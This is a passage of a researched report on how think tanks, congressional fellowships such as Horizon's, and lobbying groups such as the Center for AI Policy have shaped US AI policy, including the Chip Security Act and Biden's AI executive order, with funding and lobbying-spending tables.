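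In its annual letter, IAPS (2025) said that the bill incorporated its research. That is probably true of the substance, but the bill does not prescribe IAPS's timing method or any other. IAPS mainly gave the sponsors an answer to the objection that location checks were not feasible. It also estimated that companies could introduce the checks in as little as six months, which matches the bill's deadline, though 180 days is a common period in American legislation. CNAS and the Institute for Progress had also worked on the idea, and Eric Schmidt had co-written a report recommending something similar, so a bill might well have appeared without IAPS.

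The sponsors fit Hall and Deardorff's description of allies. Cotton chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, and John Moolenaar, one of the House sponsors, chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Both already wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, so they could find IAPS's research useful without sharing its concerns about AI.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the government to "explore" location verification, which IAPS had also recommended. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, two trade groups, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to complain of "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

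The House Rules Committee posted a marked-up version from that month that contains two concessions. It changed the requirement that chips be "outfitted with" security mechanisms to "secured by" them, which seems to leave more room for checks outside the chip. It also extended the deadline for the rule on reporting stray chips from 180 days to one year. The timing suggests that the companies' complaints had some effect, but the drafters may have had other reasons.

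Huizenga then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence act through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee has since approved the bill separately, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

Members of Congress on both sides of the Chip Security Act debate had a think tank to cite. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argued that the bill placed little burden on companies because it let them choose their method. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that location features would give attackers a new way in. A check that only signs and times a message should add less risk than one that reports a position or can disable the chip. The bill allows all of these, so the strength of the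 objection depends on which one companies adopt.

### RAND and President Biden's executive order

Critics of the chip bill objected mostly to its content, but RAND's work on AI in 2023 drew criticism because of who had funded it. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had been the founding director of CSET and then a technology adviser in the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy made several large gifts to RAND under him and let him decide how to spend them. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* (2023), its pages on three other gifts, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025) list the amounts.

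| Date | Amount | What Matheny used it for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training in technology policy and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2023 | $14 million (Politico reported $10 million) | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
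| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, RAND's graduate school, China studies and a research fund | Good Ventures |

The two AI gifts to RAND in 2023 totaled $16 million, about 3% of its annual revenue. Most of RAND does not work on AI, so the money mattered far more to the few researchers who did.

In April 2023 one of them, Jeff Alstott, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said Alstott made this request because the plan wasn't final. That is a fair reason not to publish a draft, but it is less convincing when about 40 congressional staff already have the plan.

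Both men also made their case in public. Matheny testified to the House Science Committee on 22 June and recommended policies including licensing. Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests it reinforced a concern he already had.

In October Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an important upcoming White House executive action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. President Biden signed the executive order on 30 October. Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests, and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)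 to develop safety standards.

Politico reported in December that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, saying it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND later said that Matheny had no part in writing the order. Hiday described the work as ordinary for a think tank, which does research and then shares it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

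Another Politico piece, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), reported that some RAND employees worried the organization had become a way to insert effective altruism's ideas into policy.

#### The House committee's letter

The order also led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST about the institute's plans to fund outside research. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* describes two complaints.

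One was about process. NIST staff had told committee staff on 2 November that the agency planned to give grants to two outside groups, apparently without a competition. NIST then did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

The members also criticised the quality of AI safety research, writing that groups in the field often "hide behind secrecy", "fail to provide evidence of their claims" and disagree about basic definitions. A footnote cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work without academic peer review. The letter did not name the intended grantees, but two unnamed people with knowledge of the plans told Politico that RAND was one.

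NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about the partnership. Responding to the wider criticism that autumn, Hiday said RAND's guidelines "prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes", and that researchers could discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Neither point addresses the complaint about evidence, which would apply to an unreviewed report regardless of who paid for it.

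Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher, welcomed the letter as a sign that Congress was beginning to see "how much measurement matters". Data & Society agreed in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) that the field's methods lacked scientific validity. The criticism was reasonable in 2023, when there were few established tests for dangerous capabilities. It was also a reason for NIST to pay for better research, provided it chose the researchers openly.

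#### Senator Cruz's letter and the end of the order

In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent RAND a letter asking about its part in the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony. That is good evidence of a shared programme. But the testimony came only six weeks before the order, when RAND may already have been advising the White House, so Alstott could have been recommending to the Senate what he had helped to draft.

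Much of the letter is weaker than this. Moskovitz and Tuna finance Open Philanthropy, but Cruz called it "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. The real connections were that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Matheny had joined the trust that oversees the company. Cruz also portrayed the safety provisions as a plan to control speech, although the duties he described were to report on models and test them.

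President Trump repealed the AI executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after it had lasted less than 15 months. The Center for American Progress's *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order* recorded the repeal the same day. Helping to write an executive order is much quicker than getting a bill through both chambers of Congress, but the next president can undo the order with a signature.

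The AI Safety Institute continued after the order that led to it ended, but the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. Jay Obernolte, who had signed the 2023 letter criticising the institute's grant plans, later announced a bill to make the center permanent, according to MeriTalk.

### What donors get for their money

Some of the best evidence on this comes from *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand et al., 2021), which compared the grants that large companies' foundations gave to nonprofits with the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies about proposed rules. Soon after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company's grantees had commented on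 a rule, the agency's discussion of the final version was closer to what the company had said.

An earlier paper by Bertrand and others, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), found a similar pattern in Congress. Company foundations gave more to charities in a member's district when that member joined a committee that mattered to the company.

Neither study shows that nonprofits changed their opinions for money. A company may pick nonprofits that already agree with it, and the grant may only pay for someone to write the comment. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, the donor would be subsidizing the think tank, just as the think tank subsidizes the legislator. But officials would still hear more of the donor's view, and from people who appear to have no connection with the donor.

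The same thing could happen in AI policy, though the studies are about companies opposing regulation, and most of the AI think tanks' money has come from a philanthropist. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) looked at Ben Buchanan, who went from CSET to the Biden White House under Matheny and helped design the limits on chip exports. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan says he followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner notes that donors often choose people who already agree with them, so his connection to CSET doesn't show that its funder dictated his views.

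The think tanks' safeguards mainly address a cruder danger, that a funder will dictate conclusions. Like RAND, CSET says it alone decides what to study and recommend. In 2023 it also noted that some of its researchers had emphasised AI's real-world harms as well as the long-term risks that most concerned its main donor. Open Philanthropy also stayed out of individual projects by letting Matheny decide how to spend its gifts.

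A funder can still choose which researchers can afford to work on a subject. Open Philanthropy chose Matheny partly because his past work had impressed it, so it had little need to direct his spending. More funders would help. RAND could carry on after losing any one of its philanthropic donors, and CSET now has several large donors. IAPS would have much more trouble replacing $5.75 million a year, so its researchers have more to lose if they conclude that their main funder is wrong about AI.

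## Fellowships that place AI specialists in congressional offices

A fellowship can place an AI specialist in a congressional office for a year, compared with the few hours of a researcher's time that a think tank can lend. The fellow works alongside the office's staff and takes assignments from them, but an outside organisation pays the salary, so an office with nobody who understands AI gets an expert at almost no cost. The best-known and most disputed programme in AI policy is run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

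### From application to office

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the process for Horizon's 2027 cohort. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, give references and do a short paid work test. They need to know a technology such as AI or biotechnology but don't need any policy experience. Fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, mostly on how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field.

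Matching takes place in April and May. Fellows choose which offices to approach, Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, and the offices decide whom to make offers to. Most fellows get several offers. Once a fellow starts, Horizon pays the salary and the office directs the work. Placements usually last a year and may be extended for a second.

Fellows do much the same work as other policy staff. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) describes two who came through TechCongress, an older programme founded by former House staffer Travis Moore. Victoria Houed had hoped to work on consumer protection but ended up in the Speaker's office, where she worked on a bill to extend broadband and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. Lars Erik Schonander spent his year on the Senate Small Business Committee, where he helped write proposals to renew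 a research funding programme.

Such a fellowship is a large legislative subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense. It is harder to divert to other subjects than most subsidies, because assigning an AI specialist to farm policy would waste her expertise. The office still chooses what she works on, as Houed's case shows.

Many fellows stay in government or policy work. Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government jobs. TechCongress says that 30 of the 123 fellows it had placed by mid-2025 had become full-time congressional staff. When an office hires its fellow, as the Senate Commerce Committee did with one from Horizon, the programme's influence can continue long after its money is spent.

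### Horizon and the older programmes

Horizon began in 2022 as a project of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which set aside almost $3 million for the first fellows. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped launch CSET, the Georgetown think tank. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he had run the project independently from the start, and that Horizon turns down donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. Horizon also refuses money from governments and companies, according to fundsforNGOs.

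Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million (39%). Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors who don't have to be named in the filings, so Moskovitz and Tuna's total share could be well above 39%.

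Horizon also has supporters with other views. One early donor was the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, apparently the charitable fund of Joe Lonsdale, who later reportedly backed Leading the Future. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, who became President Trump's science adviser, as a board member.

By January 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing 35 more, its largest cohort, according to its *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Most of those placed did not go to Congress. In late 2025 the Washington Examiner counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. TechCongress has placed several times as many people on Capitol Hill, even if that count leaves out some committee staff.

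The table compares the two programmes. The TechCongress figures come from Roll Call, TechCongress (2026), TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* and an *Effective Altruism Forum* post, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*

| | Horizon | TechCongress |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Congress, federal agencies and think tanks | Congress only |
| Fellows placed | More than 80 by January 2026 | 140 by February 2026 |
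| 2026 cohort | 35 | 16 |
| Training | About three months, part-time | Three weeks of orientation |
| Term | 12 months, renewable | 10 to 12 months |
| Annual pay before benefits | $130,000, or at least $190,000 for senior fellows (2027) | $73,500, or $96,720 for senior fellows (2026) |

Both programmes follow an established model. Moore copied the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's fellowships, which bring health professionals to Congress for a year. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists the foundation's programme among many others, including those of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the American Geophysical Union and the Society for Research in Child Development.

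These programmes don't necessarily achieve the partisan balance that people now expect of Horizon. The American Political Science Association's *2025 2026 Fellowship Placements* (2026) lists ten fellows in senators' personal offices, nine of them working for Democrats. Horizon's placements are more evenly split between the parties. Horizon stands out more for combining a narrow range of subjects with one dominant donor, who has strong opinions about one of those subjects.

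Some groups teach existing congressional staff instead of supplying new ones. The R Street Institute, which favours lighter regulation, offers an AI fellowship to House and Senate policy staff, according to its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*. The Foundation for American Innovation runs another for conservatives. These courses can shape how staff think about AI.

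### The rules on outside pay

The House generally forbids private money for official work. The commission that proposed the ban, which the House adopted in 1977, wanted a "wall" between official and unofficial funds, according to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual 2022 Edition* (2022). A House committee soon concluded that free labour was no different from free money, but it made an exception for fellowships that mainly benefit the fellow's education and do not give special interests an undue advantage.

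Members may choose their own fellows but may not raise money for the programmes that send them. They should not give a fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsoring organisation, or anyone else the fellow is affiliated with, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. In one of the manual's examples, a drug company pays its own scientist to spend a year with the House Science Committee. The committee may accept her if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

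It is unclear how this applies to Horizon. Horizon sells nothing and takes no policy positions, so an AI bill would hardly benefit it. Its donors may care a great deal about the bill, but the manual mentions only the sponsor and the fellow's affiliations, not the sponsor's donors. Enforcement is also weak. The committee tells fellows to follow the same standards as employees but concedes that House rules technically can't be enforced against non-employees. Responsibility falls mostly on the member who assigns the work.

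The Senate relies more on written agreements and reports. Rule 41 in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires anyone from outside government who works full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The fellow's supervisor must report who pays the fellow, and how much, at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end. A report on a Horizon fellow would name Horizon but not its donors. The senator decides whether the programme is mainly educational, according to the Senate Ethics Committee (2021). Neither Rule 41 nor the committee's guide contains the House's specific warning about duties that benefit a sponsor.

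Press accounts often cite a different legal basis, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Politico, the Washington Examiner and Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, all wrote that the Act lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. This appears to be wrong. The Act covers assignments to a "federal agency", which the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* defines as executive agencies, military departments, the courts and certain legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The definition does not list members' offices or congressional committees. The government's personnel office can add "similar" legislative agencies, but a senator's office is not very similar to the Library of Congress.

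The Intergovernmental Personnel Act does cover fellows in executive agencies. The eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2026) requires the agency to certify that the nonprofit sending the fellow is eligible and to sign a written agreement. It allows the assignment to last two years, with an extension of up to two more. The agency, the nonprofit or both may pay the salary, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges*.

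The mistake matters to anyone who wants to change the system, because amending the 1970 Act would not affect congressional fellows. It would also take a bill and probably the president's signature, whereas each chamber can tighten its own ethics rules without the other's consent.

### Politico's investigation

In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to help him develop AI legislation. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed with Senator Josh Hawley that companies should need a licence to develop advanced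 AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other Horizon fellows had worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

The article then described ties between the fellows' main funder, Open Philanthropy, and two AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and one of Open Philanthropy's officers, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

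Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He said they also should not draft legislation or educate members on subjects where their backers might gain. An Open Philanthropy web page had listed both activities as things its fellows would do. Stretton described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called it a conflict of interest.

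David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected mainly to the lack of disclosure. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that only appeared independent.

Stretton's description of the fellows as industry staffers fits Blumenthal's fellow better than the others. Most of the fellows were connected to the companies only indirectly, through Horizon, then Open Philanthropy, then Moskovitz's investments. The companies also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

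His point about policy interests is stronger, because it doesn't depend on anyone making money. Open Philanthropy openly wanted Washington to take catastrophic risks more seriously and was paying people who might help write the laws. But the same principle would stop a health foundation's fellows from working on health and end many programmes that Congress has accepted for decades. A narrower rule would be easier to defend, perhaps one requiring offices to disclose a programme's largest donors along with its name.

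### The replies

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became independent. He called the idea that money motivated Open Philanthropy or its grantees "misguided". Moskovitz said any returns from Anthropic would go back into his philanthropy. These statements address the charge of financial self-interest but not Stretton's point about policy interests.

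Zwetsloot said that Horizon does not pursue policy goals, send fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It added that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon later dropped this language from its fellowship page.

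Even without screening, a programme can attract like-minded people through the places where it is best known, which for Horizon include the *Effective Altruism Forum*. But Horizon's fellows disagree with one another. The Washington Examiner, whose coverage was mostly critical, noted that some had published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI or opposing burdensome regulation.

Heinrich's office told Politico that his fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee gave a similar answer. Young's office said his fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chip manufacturing and research. Rounds's office did not respond. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions but would not say whether the fellow was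 helping with the licensing plan, where an answer would have been most useful. Supervision also has limits when senior aides know less about AI than the fellow.

Horizon's best defence is that Congress badly needs the help. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that staff keep coming to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Congress once had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years before Republicans abolished it in the 1990s. Without fellows, many offices would rely more on briefings from companies, which have a more direct interest in the outcome than Moskovitz does.

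Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks fellowships do some good but has asked why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Zwetsloot agrees that government needs permanent experts and has said he hopes programmes like his will one day be unnecessary. Zach Graves, Hammond's colleague, estimates that a new technology office would cost nearly $100 million a year. That is a small sum for the federal government, but few politicians want to campaign for a bigger congressional staff.

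### Whether fellows change bills

The Washington Examiner's account of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, shows how hard it is to establish whether a fellow influenced a bill. Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office, and in August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. National security hawks also favour export controls for their own reasons, so Banks could well have introduced it without the fellow.

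The published evaluations of Horizon are mainly about careers. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, interviewed fellows and others in Washington for its evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The fellows all felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence. It did not trace the fellows' effect on any bill. The high share of alumni who stay in policy is also weak evidence of Horizon's effect, since people who apply probably already want a policy career.

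Horizon's matching process would allow a better test. Most fellows get several offers, so researchers could often compare an office that hosts a fellow with one whose offer the same person turned down. They could look at both offices' AI bills, amendments and hearing witnesses before and after the placement. If fellows only supply missing expertise, the offices that host them should do more AI work of the kind their members already favoured. If fellows bring their funder's priorities, those offices should shift towards catastrophic risks and chip controls, whatever their members' earlier interests.

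The comparison would be imperfect because fellows may choose offices that are already moving in a direction they like. Drafts and emails showing who wrote which clause would settle individual cases, but offices can keep them private because the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress.

### Moving between Congress and the companies

Blumenthal's fellow was not the only one from a large AI company. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that former employees do not necessarily support these companies and that some are quite critical of them. That is plausible, but former employees may still own shares in them. Senate fellows had to file a financial disclosure in 2021 only if they earned at least $132,552, and most Horizon fellows had a base salary of $105,000 in 2023. A fellow on that salary could probably have kept a stake in OpenAI private, whether or not Blumenthal's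 fellow had one. Horizon's new senior fellows, who earn $190,000 or more, would be well above the 2021 threshold.

Moore says two thirds of TechCongress's graduates go into public service or nonprofit work, which leaves about a third for everything else, including jobs at technology companies. Horizon's figure of over 90% is for "policy and government", which could include a company's policy team. Neither figure measures how many former fellows now lobby for AI companies.

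A fellow and a company lobbyist can both influence the same bill. The fellow is in the office every day and may see drafts that no lobbyist sees, but takes instructions from the office. The lobbyist has to ask for a meeting but can openly argue the company's case. A fellow who later joins a company's lobbying team brings friendships with staff and knowledge of how the office makes decisions. AI companies can easily afford to hire former fellows, since they offer salaries and shares that Congress cannot match.

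## Lobbying members and staff, and campaigning for public support

Lobbyists work outside congressional offices, so they spend much of their effort getting meetings and being asked back. Lobbyists for AI safety groups teach staff about AI's risks, ask for changes to bills, and try to show that voters and other organisations agree with them. They have much less money for this work than the AI companies do.

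### How a group works an office

The fullest public account is a May 2025 appeal for donations by Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP). CAIP was a 501(c)(4) that lobbied for mandatory safety rules from 2023 to 2025. It had two lobbyists for all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. They tried to meet with most of the staff responsible for AI policy for half an hour each, every quarter. Many of those staff had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe.

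CAIP counted 406 meetings in just under two years, or 50 to 60 a quarter. A quarter's meetings would cover only about a tenth of members' offices, so the lobbyists must have concentrated on the few that mattered most to AI policy. CAIP estimated that an average staffer can spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI.

To meet new staff, CAIP held expert panels on subjects the staff already followed, such as AI in music or education, and happy hours where they could talk to researchers. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to give interactive demonstrations of AI risks. Representative Bill Foster came for half an hour and toured the exhibits.

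Groups with more money can hire lobbyists whom congressional offices already know. ProPublica's *Lobbying by AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION* records the past government jobs of people who have lobbied for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Doug Calidas was Senator Amy Klobuchar's chief of staff. Among the group's outside lobbyists, Patrick Hayes was Senator Joe Manchin's chief of staff, and Lisa Kountoupes was a White House liaison to the House. Legis1 interprets a more recent hire as a choice of technical expertise over contacts, though ARI already had many contacts.

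Lobbyists disagree about how soon to ask members of Congress to support or oppose a bill. Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, favoured educating members first. He said this built trust "because you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill", according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Craig Albright of The Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called education "the primary thing that we do". If both sides educate Congress, the side that can send more lobbyists has an advantage.

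Green-Lowe preferred to make specific requests, because an office that doesn't know what a group wants is unlikely to provide it. A commenter on his appeal went further and complained that AI safety lobbyists hide their real views to "get in the right rooms" and then find that nobody listens when they state them. But CAIP also moderated its requests. Its lobbyists asked for mandatory private audits of the most advanced models, backed by a small government office that could block a model's release. They did not ask for a ban or pause on superintelligence research, because staff responded to that idea with blank stares and ended the meeting.

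#### Drafts, endorsements and letters

CAIP published a complete model bill in April 2024 and revised it a year later to rely more on private auditors, which it thought Republicans would prefer. It also suggested edits to other people's bills. Green-Lowe says three offices accepted its edits, which included stronger powers for a safety office and financial independence for safety officials. He did not name the offices, citing Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot check his claim. None of the three bills passed. CAIP also submitted 15 proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, some at the invitation of congressional offices.

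Endorsements take less work, and sponsors want them because most offices support only bills that seem likely to pass. One of the questions CAIP heard most often was what some other group thought of its proposals. An advocate who can answer accurately supplies the political intelligence that Hall and Deardorff include in their theory of lobbying as a subsidy. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only organisation listed as supporting the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. Green-Lowe thought the lack of other endorsements made it look to Congress as if experts did not take the risk seriously.

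Coalition letters serve the same purpose on a larger scale. In 2025 ARI helped organise a letter from 260 state lawmakers opposing a federal ban on state AI rules, according to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*. The signatories came from all 50 states and included 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, which made the objection hard to dismiss as partisan.

Members also want to know whether their own voters care. CAIP built a network of student groups at 25 colleges and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington in the autumn of 2025, but CAIP closed before then. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has a website that helps people write to their legislators. Congressional offices can easily recognise mass-produced messages, so a visit or call from a constituent who can answer questions probably counts for more.

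### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year, nearly all of it for its ten staff, and by May 2025 it had about $150,000 left. In 2024, several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, so Green-Lowe hired suitable people as fast as he could find them. In 2025 the group's funding fell by more than half. It approached Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and five other funders without success. In CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77*, staff described finishing their last projects, including an estimate of what their model bill would cost to implement.

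According to Green-Lowe, no funder gave him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some said that other projects looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding.

Staff later acknowledged that CAIP had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Disagreements about its direction contributed to two founding members leaving early. One former employee at first mainly blamed funders' attitudes, but came to think that CAIP's own failings mattered more than he had believed.

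He still thought funders were too hard on advocacy, which by his estimate receives less than 3% of the money spent on AI safety. Funders have a reason to be more cautious about advocacy than research, because clumsy advocacy can make AI a partisan issue or help pass a bad law, while unsuccessful research usually wastes only the grant. Tax law also discourages them, since donors cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4) and many foundations cannot easily make such gifts.

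Two commenters on Green-Lowe's appeal offered other explanations. One, who worked in government relations, suspected that press investigations of AI safety funding, such as Politico's, had made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work. The other suggested that funders who have invested in AI companies, or whose friends have, might avoid groups that try to slow those companies down. This commenter was not confident in the theory and gave Jaan Tallinn as a counterexample, since he was an early investor in Anthropic and had funded CAIP.

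In April 2025, while CAIP was running out of money, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received an $11.5 million grant on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The same amount would have paid for CAIP for seven years. This is consistent with CAIP staff's claim that funders preferred research to advocacy, but it doesn't show that the funders were wrong about CAIP in particular. Less than a year later, Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million. Money for political advocacy on AI had become plentiful, though much of it went to groups involved in elections.

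### What the groups and companies spend

Quarterly filings are the best way to compare companies' lobbying spending. The 2026 figures in the table come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) gives Meta's third-quarter figure.

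Most of the quarterly figures for earlier periods come from four Axios reports: *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), and two 2025 reports on the first and second quarters of that year. The OpenAI total for 2024 is from Massoglia (2025), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, and the Nvidia total for 2025 is from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

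| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $24 million | $12.3 million (July–December only) | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | $0.64 million | $4.9 million | – | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $0.25 million (October–December only) | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
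| OpenAI | $1.8 million | $1.33 million (January–June only) | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $0.37 million (October–December only) | $2.74 million (January–September only) | – | – | – |

Anthropic spent more than eight times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the last quarter of 2024, and OpenAI spent three times as much. Both still spend far less than Meta.

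The advocacy groups' totals are much smaller, even over longer periods. ARI registered to lobby in March 2024, according to U.S. Senate records, and Legis1 puts its lobbying spending at $2.81 million. CAIP reported $483,720 between late 2023 and March 2025, also according to Legis1. The Future of Life Institute, which hired the law firm Dentons, had reported about $450,000 by March 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. Encode had reported $90,000 across three filings, according to Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*. Its U.S. Senate filing shows that it has lobbied on defence as well as technology. The four totals come to about $3.8 million, less than Meta spends in one quarter.

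Companies can also send more lobbyists. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

The AI industry has far more money than advocates of regulation, but some of that money supports regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he said that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His remark appears in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Anthropic, one of the largest spenders among the AI developers, lobbies on export controls and safety standards and has given $40 million to a group that wants binding rules. POGO also notes that some companies favour more oversight.

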